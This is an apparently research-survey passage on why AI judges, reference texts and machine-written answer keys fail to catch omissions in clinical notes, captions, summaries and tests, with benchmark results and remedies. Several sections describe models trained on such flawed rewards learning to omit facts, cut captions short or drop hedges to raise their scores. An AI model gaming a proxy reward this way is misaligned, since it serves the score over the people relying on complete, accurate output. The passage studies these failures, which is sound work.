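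| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered | Omissions | Notes with an omission flagged (%) | Clean notes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3 | 31.8 |
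| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

The first four judges only had to check whether the transcript supported the note, so it's not surprising that they missed omissions. But the four that also had to look for missing information did little better.

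In real use, there is no clean version of the same note for comparison, so the last two columns matter more. The best judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The two yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about a third of the clean ones.

All the added and altered statements came from an earlier version of the benchmark, while most of the omissions were new. That difference doesn't explain the gap in results between the two groups, because the best judge's result fell only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61, when Fox and colleagues counted just the new omissions.

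Changing the instructions helped a little. Composo's own production judge had a line in its prompt saying that omissions are not errors. Deleting the line did not improve detection of omissions, but adding an instruction to report them raised it from 13.1% to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of the clean notes.

The near-chance results are partly due to settings that did not let the judges reason before answering. On a subset of the pairs, reasoning raised one completeness judge's result for omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini model, which did reason, flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of the clean ones. Its results were still much better for added or altered content (0.96) than for omissions (0.68), so this gap seems to hold more generally than the near-chance results do.

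Human reviewers may not have this gap. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. But checking messages is a different task, and Fox and colleagues did not test doctors on their own benchmark.

### Why an absence is hard to check

A judge can catch a wrong dose by looking up the drug in the transcript and comparing the doses. A missing drug allergy is harder to catch because nothing in the note points to it. The judge has to go through the transcript, identify the important facts and search the note for each one. A judge that gives a quick overall answer is unlikely to do all this.

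Models have trouble noticing missing text even when they don't have to decide what matters. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%.

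Finding added lines was much easier than finding missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems, three models found them with F1 scores of about 99.5%. The same models scored between 30.2% and 73.5% at finding lines missing from poems.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to others in its input. A deleted line leaves no words for the model to attend to. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores improved by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the placeholders also revealed the number and location of the gaps.

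The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may have particular trouble noticing that a clinical note lacks a single fact. The weakness varies with the material, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.4% on number sequences without reasoning. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Listing the facts first

A judge can avoid the open question by listing the facts in the transcript and checking whether the note contains each one. Each check is then specific, such as whether the note records the clindamycin allergy. MED-OMIT, a 2023 method, already worked this way. As Lin and colleagues describe it, a judge identifies the facts from a dialogue that a note lacks, and the method weights each missing fact by its effect on a simulated diagnosis.

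Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this idea. The first is a pipeline of separate steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades how much each of the others matters, leaving about 38.
3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. The pipeline flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

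The second version is a single prompt that tells the judge to list the facts and then check them. An automatic search for better instructions produced this prompt. It did poorly under the search's settings, which allowed no reasoning, but worked once the judge could reason. A note is flagged if it scores below 10 out of 10.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
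| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes lacking a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Flawed note rated below its twin: omissions | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Flawed note rated below its twin: added or altered content | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 (one call) |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

The single prompt's detection figures come from a majority vote over three runs. In individual runs, the prompt flagged 38.6% to 41.0% of the flawed notes and 6.2% to 9.8% of the clean ones.

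Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes lack a fact. At these rates, the single prompt would correctly flag 55 of them and wrongly flag 53 complete notes, while the pipeline would correctly flag 37 and wrongly flag 23. Both would miss most of the incomplete notes. A clinic with little time for false alarms might prefer the pipeline, especially since it specifies which fact to check.

### Why separate verdicts matter

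The list accounts for only part of the improvement. On a subset of 131 omission pairs, a judge that gave one overall score without reasoning reached 0.57. Adding the list to its prompt raised this to 0.63, and also letting the judge reason raised it to 0.70. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gives a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79.

Averaging these verdicts into a coverage score loses much of the information again. One missing fact among 38 lowers coverage by only 2.6 percentage points, and clean notes vary by about that much. On the same subset, a threshold on average coverage caught 7.6% of the flawed notes at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts to flag any note missing a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

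This rule depends on the importance grades. When Fox and colleagues extended it to moderately important facts, it caught 59.0% of the flawed notes but flagged 35.7% of the clean ones, because good notes often leave such facts out.

### Facts that the note states elsewhere

Both versions almost always miss a deletion if the note still states the fact somewhere else. The single prompt flagged 4 of 57 such notes, and the pipeline flagged none. In one example, the note reports an examination finding and cites it again in the clinician's impression. After the program deletes the finding from the examination, the impression still relies on it, but the examination no longer records it.

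It's debatable whether these are omissions, since a reader of the whole note can still find the fact. Without them, the detection rates rise to 44% for the single prompt and 31% for the pipeline. But in 55 of 61 such pairs across the benchmark, the surviving statement was under a different heading. A doctor who reads only the examination findings would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, but they haven't tested this.

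### How far the results carry over

Fox and colleagues built the benchmark by first listing the facts in a transcript. The pipeline starts the same way, and the same model made both lists, which could favour the pipeline. They therefore tested a cruder fact-checking method, with different prompts and another model making the list, and it ranked omissions about as well. A doctor also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had produced which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the doctor was one of the paper's authors, and no outside clinician has checked the benchmark's omissions.

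The detection rates did not hold for notes from the commercial scribes. Fox and colleagues tested both methods on all 87 notes with a confirmed omission and on 174 in which their panel had confirmed no failure. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 44.2% of the others. The pipeline flagged 51.7% and 22.4%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed.

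With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission and flagged 5.2% of the others. The best ordinary judge caught 29.9% and flagged 9.8%, which was much better than its performance on the benchmark, and the single prompt's advantage was smaller. Real notes can contain several failures at once, so a judge may flag a note for a reason other than the omission. In three quarters of its flags on notes with a confirmed omission, the pipeline identified the same missing fact as the panel.

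Independent research also finds that AI judges are poor at recognising incomplete medical text. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models as judges of chatbot answers to patients' questions. The researchers excluded one setting as circular. In the others, the AUROC for detecting incomplete answers ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers.

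Adding examples to the prompt raised one judge's F1 score from 0.07 to 0.61. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to judges labeling more answers incomplete, rather than getting better at distinguishing complete answers from incomplete ones. That seems right for most of the judges, but this one's AUROC, which measures how well it separates the two, also rose from 0.53 to 0.63.

Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they gave the same reason in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different ones in 30.2%. When asked about lifting weights during pregnancy, a chatbot failed to warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The clinician flagged this omission, but the judge flagged a lack of advice on when to stop exercising. Following the judge's feedback would have produced an answer that still lacked the warning.

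This study supports only part of what Fox and colleagues found. It did not test false statements, so it can't show that omissions are harder to detect than false statements. The judges also had no transcript, so they had to determine what a safe answer should contain. When a model wrote a checklist for each question in one of the datasets, AUROC was 0.50 or 0.51, which is about chance. Listing facts therefore seems to help when a source provides them, but not when the model has to work out what to list.

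### Learning what matters from older summaries

A hospital stay can produce hundreds of sentences of notes, so a detector needs to know which ones matter. OmitEHR learns this from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past:

1. GPT-5-mini compares every sentence in the notes from 5,000 hospital stays with the clinician's summary of the stay. It marks whether the summary states the sentence's content, makes a related claim or does neither.
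2. A smaller model learns to predict which sentences a clinician's summary would state or relate to.
3. For a new AI-written summary, this model ranks the sentences in the patient's notes. A language model then checks whether the summary covers the top 100.
4. The sentences that it doesn't cover become candidate omissions.

Lin and colleagues compared OmitEHR with a version in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence. Two doctors reviewed the top ten candidates from each version for 25 AI-written summaries, or 250 candidates per version. At least one doctor confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's candidates as meaningful omissions, compared with 83 of the other version's. Both doctors confirmed 71 of OmitEHR's candidates and 17 of the other version's. OmitEHR was also cheaper, at $0.03 to $0.13 per summary.

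OmitEHR's training target can still pass on clinicians' omissions. Under the labelling instructions in the first step, even an important sentence can get the lowest label if it supports no claim in the summary. If clinicians' summaries usually leave out how a patient reacted to a drug, OmitEHR learns to rank sentences about these reactions low. Those sentences are then unlikely to reach the top 100, so the language model will probably never check whether the new summary includes them.

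The doctors judged only the candidates that the two versions found, so their review can't show how often this happens. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they measured precision, not coverage, and that clinicians' summaries may lack important information. They also had clinicians label 300 sentences, but these labels too depended on what the existing summary contained. Counting how many of the other version's 83 confirmed omissions fell outside OmitEHR's top 100 would be a partial test. It would be better to have doctors list the important facts in whole records and then check whether OmitEHR mostly misses those that older summaries rarely mention.

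OmitEHR could also miss something for reasons other than inherited gaps. On average, its top 100 sentences included only 52% of those that the clinicians' own summaries reflected.

### Using such judges as rewards

These studies tested references and evaluators. None trained a note-writing model on a judge's score, so any effect on training is an inference.

Suppose a model loses one point for each problem that the judge detects. The judge detects a wrong statement with probability a and a missing fact with probability b. If the model is right about a fact with probability p, it loses an average of (1 − p) × a points by including the fact and b points by leaving it out. Including it is therefore better only if p is above 1 − b/a.

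If the judge detects half of the wrong statements but only 5% of the missing facts, the model maximizes its reward by including a fact only when it is more than 90% sure of it. Even though the developer set the same penalty for both errors, the expected penalty for a wrong statement is ten times that for an omission. This may be one reason captions shrank in *ClaimDiff-RL*.

Kumar and colleagues found more direct evidence that acting on a poorly informed judge's feedback can do harm. They had a model revise its answers on a test of following instructions, using feedback from a judge that could not see the task. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise without any feedback, the share rose to 87%. But a judge of clinical notes does see the transcript, and this experiment involved revision rather than training.

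Rewarding the pipeline's coverage score instead would encourage the model to include more facts, but the score doesn't fall when a note adds a false statement. The pipeline did worse than all eight ordinary judges at detecting added or altered content, so Fox and colleagues recommend running a separate check for unsupported statements alongside it.

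## How the omissions differ and which remedies fit each

The clinical judges checked notes against a transcript. In a seventh case, developers have a language model write an answer key, such as a list of right answers, and then reward another model for giving an answer on that list. If the list leaves out some right answers, training discourages the model from giving them.

### Answer keys written by a language model

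Suppose a model is given a list of 15 words and has to name one with a double letter. The answer key contains "kettle" and "coffee" but lacks "mirror", which is also on the list. A model that answers "mirror" gets no reward, so training makes that correct answer less likely.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write such keys, using rules that a program can check so that every right answer was known. The models were much better at judging one word at a time than at listing all the right ones. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the study to the largest, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 for judging and 0.67 for listing without reasoning, but about 0.98 for both with reasoning. Even small models could write the rule as a short program that picked out the right words almost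 perfectly. They evidently had the rule right but left out answers when they had to write the whole list in one go.

Models that reviewed the answer keys did not reliably notice missing answers. They reported a wrong answer 30 percentage points more often when the key contained one than when it didn't. For missing answers, the difference was only 9 points.

Training on these keys lowered a model's accuracy by 1.9 points compared with training on complete keys, and the drop occurred in all six pairs of runs. The drop was small because the keys contained 93% of the right answers. On a synonym task, accuracy dropped by 18.5 points. That figure is less certain because WordNet, the database that supplied the right answers, lacks some synonyms. A key can also contain wrong answers, so omissions may not explain the whole drop.

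For programming tasks, the answer key is a set of tests that a program must pass. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote tests that accepted only 36% and 44% of correct programs, often because the tests checked for requirements that weren't in the task. When Chen and colleagues discarded every set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct, false rejections fell from 58–92% to at most 5%, but only 5–39% of the sets remained. Correcting the expected outputs by running the known correct program left 3 to 11 times as many usable sets. Both repairs need a correct program, and false rejections were somewhat more common for programs written by other families of models.

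### The seven cases side by side

| Proxy target | What was dropped | Did the usual score reveal it? | Does longer output restore it? | Remedy tested and its price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions that people wrote | Counts, positions, negation, time | No, the references lack it too | Partly: more counts and positions, but no negation | Ask annotators for the content; they must write new captions |
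| Word overlap (CIDEr) | Sentence endings, details that few references mention | No, fragments raised the score | Not tested | Score the end marker; about 2 points of CIDEr |
| Preference for fewer wrong objects | Real objects | No, CHAIR improved | Hardly: 2–9% of lost coverage in three of four models | Add objects from the base model's caption; over half of them were wrong |
| AI judge's overall score | Facts, especially counts | No, the reward rose | Not tested | Have the judge list differences; every image needs a reference |
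| Reference summaries | Messages, qualifications | Only if the reference had them | Not tested | Point out missing facts for a revision; someone must find them first |
| Clinicians' notes or a judge's verdict | Clinical facts | Hardly: 8.3% of incomplete notes flagged, and 6.5% of clean ones | Not tested | List the facts and check each; $0.45 per note, and three quarters of omissions still missed |
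| Machine-written answer keys | Right answers | No, the key marks them wrong | Largely for GPT-5.1: reasoning first raised its F1 for listing from 0.67 to about 0.98 | Discard tests that reject a correct program; 61–95% of them are lost |

Most of these remedies require a person or program to specify the wanted content before anyone checks or rewards the output. Annotators' instructions, reference captions and lists of clinical facts all do this, so they can't restore content that nobody thought to specify. Scoring the end marker takes little work because it applies to every caption, whatever the photograph shows.

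### Which checks reveal which omissions

The omissions take six forms, and a check that reveals one can be useless for another.

- *Whole categories that never appear.* Human captions hardly ever contain negation. Comparing a model's caption with a human one can't reveal this because both lack it. Questions based on what readers need can reveal it, and so can a keyword search of the training captions, which Kamath and colleagues used.
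- *Cut-off endings.* A program can find captions that end in "with a" by checking the last word. A hallucination check finds nothing false in them, and CIDEr gives them extra credit if it ignores the end marker.
- *Fewer distinct items at the same length.* Word counts miss this form. At equal coverage, the captions of Lee's tuned models were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the base model's. Counting mentions doesn't help much either, since 57% to 65% of object mentions repeated a kind of object that the caption had already named. Counting each kind once does reveal the loss.
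- *Shorter, safer text.* Average length reveals this form early in training, but not which facts have gone. The hallucination rate makes the change look like an improvement.
- *Lost qualifications.* Changing "may be depressed" to "is depressed" hardly affects word overlap, and a count of objects or topics ignores it. A judge that checks only for support has a chance of catching it, because the new claim goes further than the source. Altering the qualification in the source can also reveal the loss, but only if someone has already chosen which one to test.
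- *Right answers that a model stops giving.* Accuracy on the incomplete key can't reveal these, and may rise as they disappear. Testing the key with answers known to be right can expose the gap before training starts.

Most of these checks are easy to combine. A developer who tracks length, distinct items and final words during training would notice three of the six forms of omission without a judge. To catch missing categories and lost qualifications, a person has to decide what matters.

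### How strong the causal evidence is

In most of the studies, the content was in the input, so they meet the first part of the three-part test. The ranking below, from strongest evidence to weakest, therefore depends mainly on whether the model could produce the content under other conditions and whether changing the target changed the omissions.

1. *The AI judge's overall score and CIDEr's cut-off endings.* In both cases, researchers changed only the reward and the omissions changed with it. *ClaimDiff-RL* also had captions from before reinforcement learning, which contained more of the missing facts. The evidence that CIDEr removed rare details is weaker, because models had already learned to leave many of them out by imitating human captions.
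2. *Answer keys.* Chen and colleagues changed only the key, and accuracy fell in every pair of runs. But accuracy is an indirect measure of omission, since it doesn't show which right answers the model stopped giving.
3. *Preference optimisation.* The tuned models all started from the same base model, which could name about half of the objects that three of them missed. The tuning therefore probably caused much of the loss. It is less clear which feature of the target was responsible, because the four versions differed in several ways at once. Lee makes no causal claim about the training.
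4. *Human captions.* New instructions clearly changed what people wrote. The effect on models rests on correlations, a small gain in counting when asked, and Jiang and colleagues' training on captions of missing objects, which had no matching control. Many of the models also failed direct questions, so they don't clearly pass the second part.
5. *Dialogue summaries.* The models in OLDS all learned from the same kind of reference, and nobody changed the references to see what would happen. Zhang and colleagues' work on agent histories in *SumOne* is much stronger evidence, because they compared two rewards on the same starting model, but it concerns a different target.
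6. *Clinical notes.* Any effect on training is a prediction, since none of the studies trained a note-writing model on these targets.

This order reflects how well the studies identify a cause, not how much harm the omissions do. An allergy missing from a clinical note can do far more harm than a caption that ends in "with a".

### When a wrong target adds text

The same kind of training can make text longer instead. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that reward models often give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful the answers are.

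But reward models can be biased toward either long or short answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, whether or not it is padded. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the shorter correct answers but usually chose the padded ones. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this may have overcorrected.

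The evidence about human raters is less direct. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes length as a recurring example of what reward models wrongly learn from human judgements. Raters may not like length for its own sake, though, since the longer answers in the training data may also have been better. Raters also sometimes prefer the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test from real votes on chatbot answers, using only pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. Because the test includes only such pairs, it doesn't show how common they are.

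Whether a target lengthens or shortens text depends on what it credits, what it penalises and whether extra words cost anything. Suppose a model is 80% sure of a detail:

- If a right detail earns one point and a wrong one costs nothing, adding it is worth 0.8 points on average.
- If a right detail earns nothing and a wrong one costs one point, adding it loses 0.2 points.
- If a right detail earns one point, a wrong one costs one point and the extra words cost 0.7, adding it loses 0.1 points. Without the charge for length, it would gain 0.6.

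The captioning results mostly fit this pattern. *CapRL* rewarded answers to questions and didn't restrict length, and its captions became about three times as long. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, judges that penalised false claims more than omissions made captions shorter. CIDEr penalises any difference in length from the human-written references, so it keeps captions close to that length. But the pattern doesn't reliably predict results, because an AI judge may also reward qualities that its instructions don't mention. UnifiedReward, for example, shortened captions to almost nothing.

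Charging for length can itself remove the wrong things. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with this reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

With the length penalty's weight, λ, at 8, removing 50 tokens raises the reward by 4 points if the reward model's score stays the same. The penalty shortened answers as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. With λ at zero, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the length penalty caused the change.

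Training may remove qualifications this way. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure." One of the five was the reward model in Lamparth's experiment, where that preference alone didn't make the trained model more confident. The length penalty may have made the difference, since hedges add length and bring little reward. However, the experiment measured stated confidence and didn't track which phrases disappeared.

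Long text can still omit a great deal. Even VCap's very long captions had about eight confirmed omissions per image. If a target rewards only some kinds of content, or fails to penalise repetition, a model can write at length and still leave other content out.

### Weak perception and long inputs

A model might leave out a detail because it can't see it, whatever its target, but a general decline in vision can't explain the facts missing from captions in *ClaimDiff-RL*. If vision had declined, the models whose captions lost facts should also have become worse at answering questions about images. Instead, training on the overall score without a reference raised the average on five tests of visual questions from 58.2 to 60.1. Those tests cover different skills, so the average could hide a loss in one of them, such as counting.

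The evidence on preference optimisation supports the same conclusion. Lee found no significant difference between the tuned models and the base model on MMStar, a test with 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. The base model had also seen some of the objects that the tuned models left out. Among the objects that only it named, its confidence separated the right ones from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.69, which fell almost to chance when Lee swapped in a different photograph.

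Weak perception is still a good explanation for other omissions. On AMBER, the base model named only 15% to 18% of the objects that the same three tuned models missed, so most of those objects may have been hard for any version to recognise. When models are trained on human captions, it is hard to tell whether an omission comes from weak perception or from an incomplete target, because gaps in the captions can also weaken perception.

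Limited attention to long inputs is a more plausible alternative explanation for omissions in summaries and clinical notes. In OLDS, omissions were more common in summaries of meetings than in the data as a whole, as one would expect if models lose track of long conversations. But meetings also contain more content to leave out, so this comparison can't establish that limited attention is the cause.

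Other results show that the problem doesn't require a long input. The models that wrote incomplete answer keys had only 15 words to search. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B a form with a checkbox for every word, so that it couldn't skip any, F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below the 0.76 it reached when judging words one at a time. In the clinical study by Fox and colleagues, judges missed most omissions even though a model could list nearly all the known facts from similar transcripts. That model could evidently read a long transcript, at least when asked to list its contents.

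Limited attention and a faulty target can also be parts of the same cause, because a judge that overlooks gaps rarely penalizes the model it trains for omissions. To separate them, researchers could train two copies of a note-writing model on the same transcripts, one with an ordinary judge and one with a judge that checks a list of facts. If both copies omitted the same facts, the model's own limits would be the better explanation.
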